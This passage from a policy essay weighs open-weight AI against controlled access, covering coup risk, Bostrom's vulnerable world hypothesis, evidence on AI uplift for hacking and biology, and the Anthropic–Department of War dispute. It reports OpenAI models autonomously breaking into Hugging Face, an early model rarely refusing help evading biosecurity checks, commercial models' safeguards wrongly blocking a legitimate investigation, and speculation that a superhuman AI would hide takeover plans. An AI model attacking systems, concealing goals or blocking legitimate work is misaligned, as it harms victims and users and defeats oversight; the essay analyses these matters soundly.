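Several parties can also share control over access. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise strongly against letting one actor alone hold a dangerous capability. They propose sharing it with outside auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of more than one branch of government, who could watch one another's use of it. This would lower the risk of a coup without giving the capability to terrorists. Someone who distrusts every developer and every government department can therefore still support controlled access, as long as enough of them share the control.

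### What the holders might do with it

In the twentieth century, governments such as those of Russia, Germany and China killed more than 100 million civilians. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 book chapter, that these governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. He argues that they used the rest mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. That weakens the hope that a dictator made secure by AI would have no reason to terrorise anyone.

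Owning powerful AI may corrupt people who were nothing like Stalin when they started. People who worry about a single dominant AI project sometimes compare it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which wise and powerful characters refuse because they fear what it would do to them. People behave decently partly because others can criticise them, refuse to work with them or take their business elsewhere, and someone who no longer needs anybody is free of these pressures. A project that looks likely to win such power will also attract people who want it.

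These reasons for doubt don't show that any particular developer would attempt a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suspect that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along. They also think even powerful people have a reason to support safeguards now, while none of them knows who will get the opportunity. But the argument for wide access doesn't require a coup to be likely. Ines estimates that the danger from the public is low, so a 0.3% yearly chance of a coup is enough for her to reject control.

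Some objections to concentrated power don't depend on how the holder will use it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody else could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. By this standard, a company able to overrule everyone would wrong them even if it governed well. Konwinski has a similar complaint about Anthropic, despite thinking that many people at the leading developers are thoughtful and serious. The complaint is less about the company's decision than about its belief that it had the right to make it. Trust is not a crux for someone who reasons like this, because proof that the company was benevolent wouldn't change their mind.

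### Whether such a government would last

The main totalitarian governments did not last very long, as Caplan noted on Econlib (2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. In both countries, the worst period ended when the leader died and others took over. A ruler who could leave the government to AI systems that kept the ruler's goals might prevent such a change.

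Hadshar also credits rival countries with helping to end past dictatorships. Other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long and very visible competition with countries that ran their economies differently. If one country got so far ahead in AI that it dominated all the others, no rival would be left to conquer or outcompete it. Even if no country dominated, several dictatorships might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement that divided the world between them, although Hadshar isn't sure this is technically possible. She is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, but thinks ten years of such a government would be bad enough.

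On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, this is about 0.005% a year, far below Ines's 1%. But Caplan was estimating something much rarer, because a fifty-year dictatorship in one country would count for Ines and not for him. He also made the estimate long before AI could do much skilled work.

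Caplan warned in the same work that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, which Caplan considers the greater threat. This is a good reason to want many independent countries, and perhaps to oppose a single international AI project, but a weak reason to give every citizen a copy of the most capable model.

### The case for open weights in 2026

Many supporters of open models point to problems that people already have. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein (2026) describes a dissident who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI assistant to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, her government can demand them from the company, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. Running a model on her own computer avoids these risks. Closed services also tend to require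 a credit card, which billions of people don't have.

Through the Human Rights Foundation, Gladstein has spent two years helping campaigners use AI. Some have used AI assistants to write apps for the families of jailed dissidents and to find ways to communicate when the internet is down.

This argument doesn't depend on predictions about robot armies or on companies having bad intentions, since even a well-meaning company may have to obey the government of a country where it does business. Its weak point is that the dissidents who most need privacy may not own a computer that can provide it, because, as Gladstein admits, models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants that activists need.

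Defenders of computer systems may also need models that no supplier can restrict. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team first tried to use commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The team instead ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. Soon afterwards OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while it was testing their hacking skills. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, examines the awkward result for Washington that an American company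 had used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American models.

The incident is good evidence that defenders should have a capable model they can run themselves, but weaker evidence against controlled access. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and OpenAI later let the company into a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its hacking tools. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might never have needed GLM-5.2. But such a programme requires the developer to decide in advance who counts as a defender, and the developer might leave out a small hospital or an exiled newspaper.

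The most prominent statement of the case is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July with 25 companies and organisations as its first signatories. The signatories concede that published models cannot be withdrawn and that altered copies are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They worry about concentrated power mainly as a market with too few suppliers, and the letter does not mention coups or dictators. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to expand access to computing power.

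Many of the signatories would profit from wide access to open models. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run them, Dell sells the servers and Hugging Face hosts the files. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Amazon and CoreWeave, which rent out computers. Palantir also signed, and its customers include armies and intelligence agencies, which some supporters of open models fear. Anthropic is not on the list, but OpenAI and Google are, even though they keep their best models closed. They could sign easily because the letter asks the government not to restrict open models and doesn't ask any company to publish one.

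Closed developers also have commercial interests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading ones that July of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Because both sides have so much money at stake, companies' statements about open models are poor evidence of whom they trust.

### Whether wide access would prevent a seizure of power

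Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the model but not the computers to run it on. *AI-enabled coups* includes an estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a model able to do expert work. Suppose a company runs 100 million copies, and a million citizens each run one copy of the same model at home. The citizens' combined AI workforce is 1% the size of the company's, and they still have to find one another and agree on what to do. Hadshar expects AI to widen such gaps, because the rich will be able to turn money directly into more AI workers.

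Supporters can reply that private citizens would not be the only users of a published model, because universities, rival companies and other governments could run it in their own data centres. Some useful work is cheap, as AISI's simulated network attack showed. Konwinski, who co-founded two of the letter's signatories, Databricks and Perplexity, rejects unconditional openness. He proposes a research commons with its own large supply of computing power, where independent scientists could work on the most capable models. He admits that even a well-funded commons would have less money than the largest developers. It would give outsiders some computing power, which downloading a model does not, but it would need managers to decide who could use it.

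One objection to wide access is that dictators can download open models too. Gladstein answers that authoritarian states, China in particular, already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so their opponents can't do without it. This is persuasive about China, which builds its own models, but less so about a dictatorship with no AI industry. A closed developer could refuse to serve that country's secret police, but nobody can take back an open model. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, China's president, Xi Jinping, praised openness in AI a week before the letter appeared, so at least one authoritarian government seems to think it has more to gain from openness than to fear.

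Open weights also undermine a safeguard against coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup and to keep records of what users ask. A head of state with a data centre could remove the refusals from a published model and keep no records. The best reply is probably that a closed developer's executives could do the same to their own model, and nobody outside the company would then have a model to match it.

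The most dangerous model may also be one that outsiders don't know about. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a policy of publishing finished products would not have given anyone else access to it. Developers already use new models internally for months before release. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous.

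Open models give some protection even here. Hugging Face contained the attack and investigated it with an open model that was well behind the leading closed ones at hacking. People who work with models only a few months old can also make better guesses about what a secret one can do. But requiring developers to disclose what their internal models can do would address the secrecy more directly, without making them publish any weights.

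How much wide access would help depends on how the plotters intend to take power.

| Route to power | What the plotters rely on | What outsiders could do with a published model |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that obey the leader | Command rules and rushed purchasing | Very little, because the army and the law decide whom the robots obey |
| Secret loyalties | Nobody else can detect them | Search the published model, though not a separate military version |
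| Hacking the army's robots | A large lead in hacking | Help defenders to find and fix some of the flaws first |
| A secret drone force | Factories and computing power | Little, unless they have factories and computing power as well |
| Gradual capture of a democracy | Better strategy and information | Give courts, journalists and opposition parties similar advice |

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's recommendations broadly fit this pattern. They would offer AI for strategy and general office work to the public wherever possible, since its wide use seems mostly beneficial. They would give hacking AI to the defenders of critical systems first, and would not share AI for military research widely. They fear concentrated power about as much as anyone in this debate, but still want controlled access to the most dangerous capabilities.

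Ines could come to agree with them without trusting the company or the government any more than she does now. By her estimates, control adds 0.8 percentage points to the yearly risk of a seizure of power and removes only 0.09 points of misuse risk, so she rejects it. But suppose she came to believe that nine-tenths of that added risk would remain even if the developer published the model, because the plotters would still have the computers, the factories and the army. Publishing would then avoid only 0.08 points of risk, and she would narrowly prefer control.

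## The argument from distrust of the public to controlled access

Tom wants the developer to sell supervised access to the hacking model, and he would insist on it for a model that could teach someone to start an epidemic. His argument has five steps:

1. AI will make some mass-casualty attacks cheap enough for an individual or a small group.
2. Among millions of users, a few will want to carry out such an attack.
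3. Defences will not improve fast enough to stop them.
4. Somebody with the power to enforce limits must therefore restrict access before the first attack.
5. Whoever does this is less dangerous than the attackers would be.

This argument is mostly about technology, but it also involves two judgments about trust. Tom distrusts a few members of the public and has more trust in whoever controls access.

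### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the fullest version of the argument, though he is writing about technology in general. He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody was being especially careful.

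Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to work out why. After a few cities were destroyed, the police might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for hiding them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks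 down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

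- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

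Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

A technology can be a black ball even if not everyone could use it. Bostrom imagines many teams of five semi-skilled people, each working for a year. If each team could make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if each could make a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

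Bostrom doubts that improving people's motives would help much. Suppose 10,000 people belong to the apocalyptic residual, and the number needed to devastate civilisation with some new weapon is unknown. It could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. Devastation is then certain, because the residual has enough people whatever the number is. Halving the residual to 5,000 would prevent this only if more than 5,000 were needed, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom's own guess is that halving the residual would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

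Even if Ines's estimate of the residual is a tenth of Tom's, she should still put the probability that this weapon devastates civilisation at 75%. Their different opinions of the public make little difference here, although they made a large difference in the earlier break-even calculation, which treated a single successful attack as a catastrophe and assumed that decades might pass without one.

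The easily made bomb is only one kind of black ball. Another is a technology that gives such an advantage to whichever powerful state strikes first that even fairly peaceful governments feel they have to attack. A third gives millions of ordinary people an incentive to do small harms that add up, as a much worse version of global warming would. Bostrom suspects that more government control over citizens might make the first-strike problem worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Someone who accepts the whole hypothesis could therefore still fear governments more than the public.

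### Preventive policing, global governance and Bostrom's caution

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks stopping all invention would be impossible, and disastrous if it were possible, although he favours delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would work only if it reached nearly everyone. That leaves extremely effective policing inside every country and strong governance over all countries.

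Bostrom illustrates what such policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the images and may ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year and could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. It would also prevent a lot of ordinary crime.

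Under the hypothesis, global governance is necessary because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could let someone start a pandemic that killed people everywhere. The governing body would not have to be democratic or even a world government. One superpower that could impose its will on everybody else in an emergency would be enough, which is close to what Ines most fears.

Both remedies would have to be ready in advance. In Bostrom's example, a laboratory publishes a paper and a blogger soon explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or hours to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build. One option is to build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which is dangerous even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

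Bostrom is much more careful about surveillance and world government than his reputation suggests. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* lists ways in which surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority crush unusual ways of living. It also warns that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better system. Bostrom discusses these dangers only briefly because readers already know them, and he does not say whether the remedies would be worth having overall. He argues that the hypothesis adds a reason in their favour, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often miss this, and reads Bostrom as saying that mass surveillance is necessary only if one malicious act could kill billions.

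Bostrom also suggests ways to make surveillance safer. The system could require consent from several independent parties before it operates, and each party could see only the information it needed. A well-meant system built in calm times might even lower the risk of totalitarianism, if it kept a government from building a harsher one in a panic.

Tom's policy is far milder than requiring everyone to wear a camera around their neck. It may also be too weak by Bostrom's reasoning, because restricting dangerous information is at best a stopgap when others can rediscover it. In AI, other developers usually take some months to do so. Controlled access could still be worth having if defenders used those months well, but it would not by itself make a vulnerable world safe.

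### A monopoly shared by the United States and China

In the LessWrong post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a writer called Felix applies similar reasoning to AI. An offence-dominant weapon costs far less to use than to defend against. For instance, attackers could release two epidemics at once for much less than a country would spend preparing for several. A government could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on intercepting missiles, and the enemy could still send a bomb to Washington in a shipping container. Felix accepts that defences such as screening DNA orders might work against one weapon, but expects superhuman AI to make many weapons possible, and attackers might need only one that lacks a good defence. Felix favours acting early because training a given AI system gets cheaper every year, and enforcement becomes more intrusive as more people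 can afford to train one.

Felix expects the American and Chinese governments to nationalise their leading developers and then cooperate to keep the most dangerous AI from everyone else, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Ordinary people would still have AI, but without the dangerous abilities. For example, a superhuman AI medical researcher could invent drugs for them but would refuse to design a plague.

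Felix thinks life under such a monopoly would probably be tolerable, though few people would be happy with it. He argues that AI would create so much wealth that giving everyone a good life would cost the rulers a tiny fraction of it, so only a few of them would need to care. More ruthless rulers could not simply push the kind ones aside, because the kind ones would also have terrible weapons and could threaten to retaliate. Felix compares this to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect it from a much stronger United States. He treats this outcome as a worst case and would prefer to guarantee everyone's welfare and political rights from the start.

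The first replier objects that slightly altruistic rulers may also enjoy dominating people, and that many of them feel this urge much more strongly than altruism. A ruler might spend a thousandth of his income on everyone's comfort and another thousandth on humiliating them. The replier uses North Korea as an argument against Felix, since its weapons protect a government whose citizens have nothing to threaten it with. In the replier's view, ordinary people lose their rights when they cannot threaten their rulers. A slave who mines diamonds is economically valuable but still a slave, whereas peasants gained political power once they could learn to shoot a knight. The replier therefore thinks it would be good for ordinary people to have cheap weapons that could hurt the powerful, and doubts that a terrorist cell could ever defeat an army with them.

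The reply is right that a little altruism is not much protection. Its remedy is much less convincing, because a peasant can aim a gun at a particular knight, whereas an engineered virus would kill other peasants as well. Most people would never carry out a threat to release one, so the threat would be a poor way to bargain with a ruler, and the apocalyptic residual would release one without bargaining. Guns also can't fully explain political rights, since women won the vote in many countries without threatening anybody with an army. The reply gives good reasons to spread some kinds of power, such as votes and money, but hardly any to spread the means of starting epidemics.

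Felix's argument also relies heavily on the fifth step. The benevolent rulers stay safe by threatening catastrophe, so everyone else has to trust a handful of politicians and executives with weapons that Felix thinks nobody else should have. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, another post about superhuman AI, defends such trust by claiming that most people are good when circumstances are good, and that completely secure power would be the best circumstance. The post puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%.

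Such optimism would substantially change the break-even calculation. If a seizure of power has a 10% chance of being as bad as a misuse catastrophe and otherwise does no harm, its expected harm is a tenth of that catastrophe's. On the original figures, control removes 0.9 percentage points of yearly misuse risk, which could now justify adding up to 9 points to the 0.2% yearly risk of a seizure that exists without control. The highest acceptable yearly risk of a seizure therefore rises from 1.1% to about 9.2%. But the post's main evidence is a view of human nature, and no ruler in history has had perfectly secure power. Caplan's account of the twentieth century, in which totalitarian governments were far more brutal than they needed to be, makes the optimistic view hard to accept.

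### How much AI already helps hackers

The need for drastic remedies depends first on how much AI helps attackers, and the evidence is clearest for hacking. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 27 reported attacks with known or suspected AI use in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI did some or all of the attack work itself in 79 of the 2026 attacks, compared with 13 in 2025. The database counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from people looking harder.

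Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers take software that security testers wrote to check their clients' systems and run it with cheap open models, or with closed models bought through illegal resellers. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the first five confirmed attacks with AI agents in Switzerland succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure.

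The NCSC's account is less alarming than these numbers. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made them faster and more thorough, and cut their costs. It also made them noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future tools may be quieter. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in the most capable models changes the risk for every organisation.

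AI also helps agencies and companies defend themselves by analysing network traffic and finding flaws, according to a US Government Accountability Office report covered in EconoTimes' *GAO Says AI Expands Cyberattack Reach While Aiding U.S. Defenders* (2026). But the NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can try again if its AI makes a mistake, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its AI shuts down the wrong computer.

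This is good evidence that AI makes hacking easier and that defences are lagging for now, but much weaker evidence for Tom's first step, which is about attacks that kill very large numbers of people. According to an FBI warning about one of the tools, the attackers include government-sponsored groups, so not all of the misuse comes from the public.

### How much AI helps with biology

Many people, including Anthropic's chief executive, think biology favours attackers more than software does, but the evidence on how much AI helps is more mixed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.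 The AI models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them.

Laboratory work has been harder for AI to teach. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either AI models or the internet alone for a series of laboratory tasks that modelled part of the work of making a virus. The group with AI was not significantly more likely to complete the tasks. A later statistical estimate put the AI group's success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have helped quite a lot or slightly hindered the beginners.

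Many readers took this as a sign that practical skill, which people learn only by doing, was still a strong barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found another reason. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to choose the right materials, but only 12 succeeded at the bench. Only 29 of the 56 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and the others often hadn't because a model had given them bad advice. Success at the practical stage might therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original figures suggested. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

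These findings make the trial less reassuring, but they don't show that today's models would help a beginner succeed. The people who used workable materials may just have been better scientists. A new trial with 2026 models would settle more than any reanalysis. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on their own and colleagues' laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that nobody should rely on inexperience for security. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, warns against the opposite mistake of treating scores on biology tests as estimates of real danger.

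People who already have the skills may be the bigger worry. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company stopped them although no law required it to. Anthropic could do this because the scientists were using its service. If they had downloaded an open model, nobody at the company would have seen what they asked, which is a strong practical point in Tom's favour.

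Developers' safeguards can also fail without the developer noticing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's newest model before its release in November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no clear jump in biological ability over earlier models. But when OpenAI turned off the separate filters that screen conversations, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading safety checks on biological orders. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. Tom's preferred controller can evidently make mistakes, though outsiders with early access can catch some of them.

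### The case for waiting for a small attack

Someone can share most of Tom's fears and still oppose restricting open models now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that open models can last, but would rather wait for this to become clear than campaign for a ban. He sympathises with supporters of open models because only an open model can truly belong to its user. He thinks such ownership might separate free citizens from "corporate serfs" in a future that runs on AI.

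In an August 2026 essay, Alexander argues that governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People who worry about AI have limited influence, and he wants them to use it on dangers that would give no useful warning, such as a takeover by superhuman AI, because a clever AI would hide its plans until it was sure to win. He expects misuse to give plenty of warning. If criminals use open models to hack companies, the damage may run into billions of dollars, but he expects the government to ban the models long before the internet collapses.

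Biological attacks frighten Alexander more, but he takes comfort from how bad most bioterrorists have been at killing people. The median number of deaths is zero among the incidents without state involvement on Wikipedia's list, which leaves out some plotters whom the police caught before they could attack. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale up to mass killing. Alexander also reasons that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He predicts that the government will panic and ban everything after a small attack, such as anthrax letters that kill two people instead of one.

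Alexander then raises the best objection to his own argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase in effectiveness. Getting from one to the other takes about nine more doublings, or three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. With one serious attempt every ten years on average, the chance of any attempt in that time is only 26%. Alexander answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If attempts came every two years on average, the chance would rise to 78%. He adds that hacking alone should be enough to get the government's attention.

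This answer helps, but a median of zero deaths doesn't rule out a catastrophe. If 99 attacks killed nobody and one killed millions, the median would still be zero. Contagious diseases also don't grow more dangerous in small steps. On Righetti's figures, most attacks with an engineered virus would fizzle out and might attract little notice, so there could be no obvious warning before a catastrophe.

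Hacking has already provided some warning, and not all governments have panicked. The NCSC responded to the autumn's attacks mainly by advising organisations to fix known weaknesses. This doesn't refute Alexander, since nobody had suffered the kind of disaster he has in mind, but it suggests that a government may get used to a slowly growing problem. A ban after the first disaster would also leave existing copies of open models in circulation. That would be a serious problem if the warning came late, though a minor one if the models made attackers only twice as effective.

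Ines has a different reason to dislike the plan. If governments do overreact, a leader could most easily demand emergency control over AI, and keep it, in the months after an attack. Bostrom's suggestion that people should build safeguards in calm times is a reason not to wait, even for someone who fears governments more than terrorists. A modest restriction that several parties supervise today might prevent a much worse one later.

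Alexander's advice is also partly about political tactics. He thinks the coalition behind open models is too strong to defeat before a disaster, and that trying would waste influence. This is a reason not to lobby for a ban, but it has little bearing on whether a developer should publish a particular model, because Tom's developer can keep the hacking model closed without support from Congress.

### Remedies that give somebody more power

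Even if Ines accepted everything Tom believes about terrorists, she could object that almost every remedy strengthens the people she fears. Vetting users lets a company decide who may have the best tools. Licensing lets a government decide which companies may operate, and the surveillance Bostrom describes would let the police see into every home.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates this trade-off for four possible futures. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

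| Future | Risk of misuse | Risk of harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| One US government project | Low | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | Medium |
| An international system able to halt AI | Low | Medium |
| Rival states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Low | Medium |

Moving from private companies to a government project trades one danger for the other, as Ines would predict. Barnett and Scher doubt that better defences could make light regulation safe enough, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. But their ratings don't support the complaint in the case of an international halt. They rate a halt as lowering the risk of misuse without raising the risk of lock-in above its level under private development, because it would keep dangerous AI from governments and companies as well as the public. The ratings are the judgements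 of two people who favour a halt, and a halt would need inspectors with a good deal of power over the world's computer chips.

Defenders of controlled access object that measures against concentrated power tend to spread dangerous technology, and that nobody can take it back once it has spread. They can also point out that even excellent defences would take time to install, and somebody has to hold the dangerous models in the meantime. This is a fair case for temporary control, but it leaves open how to make the controller give the models up, so Ines will want an end date that somebody else can enforce.

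A better answer is to control the dangerous materials instead of the AI. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a forum post, argues for regulating the physical steps that an attacker can't avoid, such as buying synthetic DNA and specialised equipment. These checks would work about equally well whether models were open or closed, and they would still work if someone removed a model's safeguards. They also don't give anyone control over AI in general. The post also warns that if public access were delayed, companies would go on using their newest models for research while everyone else had weaker ones.

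Bostrom proposes several measures of this kind for biology, including background checks for some laboratory staff and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order. He would also invest in disease monitoring and air filtration, which protect people without controlling anybody. Ines should find most of this easy to accept, because controlling the DNA suppliers would not come close to giving a president control of the army. Felix objects that such measures might stop one kind of weapon and leave others that nobody has yet thought of.

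The physical approach also does little about hacking, because an attacker who already has a computer and an open model doesn't need to buy anything suspicious. Stopping this kind of misuse requires restricting the models or strengthening the targets, and restricting the models gives more power to whoever controls access to them.

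## Trusting some governments or developers and not others

Tom would let either a company or a government control the hacking model, as long as the public could not download it. But in 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought twice over who should decide how people use Anthropic's Claude models, so anyone with Tom's views had to choose between the company and the government.

Tom therefore needs separate estimates for the company and the government. Suppose he thinks the yearly risk of a lasting seizure of power is 0.4% if the company controls the model and 1.5% if the government does. His break-even is 1.1%, so he prefers the company's supervised service to publishing the model, but prefers publishing it to handing it to the government. If the government were about to nationalise the company, he and Ines might both want the weights released first.

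Someone else could reverse these two numbers. Voters can remove a president and judges can overrule one, but customers can't vote out a chief executive. A person who cares most about this will want officials to decide how the most capable models are used, and will be alarmed that a company could refuse the army. Many other people are fairly comfortable with their own country's institutions and fear only foreign ones, which for a Brazilian include both Anthropic and the US government.

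| Whom the person distrusts most | Whom the person trusts more | Who should hold control |
|---|---|---|
| Their own government | Private developers | Developers, who should be free to refuse the state |
| Private developers | Their own government | Officials, perhaps through one national project |
| Rival foreign governments | Their own government and developers | Domestic institutions, with chips kept from the rivals |
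| All foreign suppliers | Their own country's institutions | Whoever can run an open or home-built model locally |
| Any institution acting alone | Several institutions that check one another | A group in which nobody can act without the others |

Only the fourth row leads naturally to open weights, and even there a country could build its own closed model instead. Trust also varies by task, so one person can fit different rows on different questions.

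### What Anthropic and the Department of War each refused

The first dispute was about a contract. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting weapons kill without a person's decision.

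The Department of War wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records, too many for its staff to read, and an AI system could combine them into a file on every citizen. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, also stressed the importance of using AI to defend democracies, so he was not objecting to military use in general.

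The department refused to let a supplier limit it beyond what the law required. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that no company would hold a veto over the department. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) raised the practical objection that the two categories had large grey areas and the department could not negotiate every case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone them for permission whenever it needed an exception. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a company executive's approval.

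Each side had a reasonable point about the other. A promise to obey the law gives little protection if the law is out of date, or if the people who interpret it all answer to one president. Anthropic's restrictions depended on the judgement of unelected executives. They also existed only in a contract. Anthropic could neither see what the department asked Claude nor stop a forbidden use, so it was already trusting the department to keep its word.

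### The designation and the two court rulings

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to the country and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

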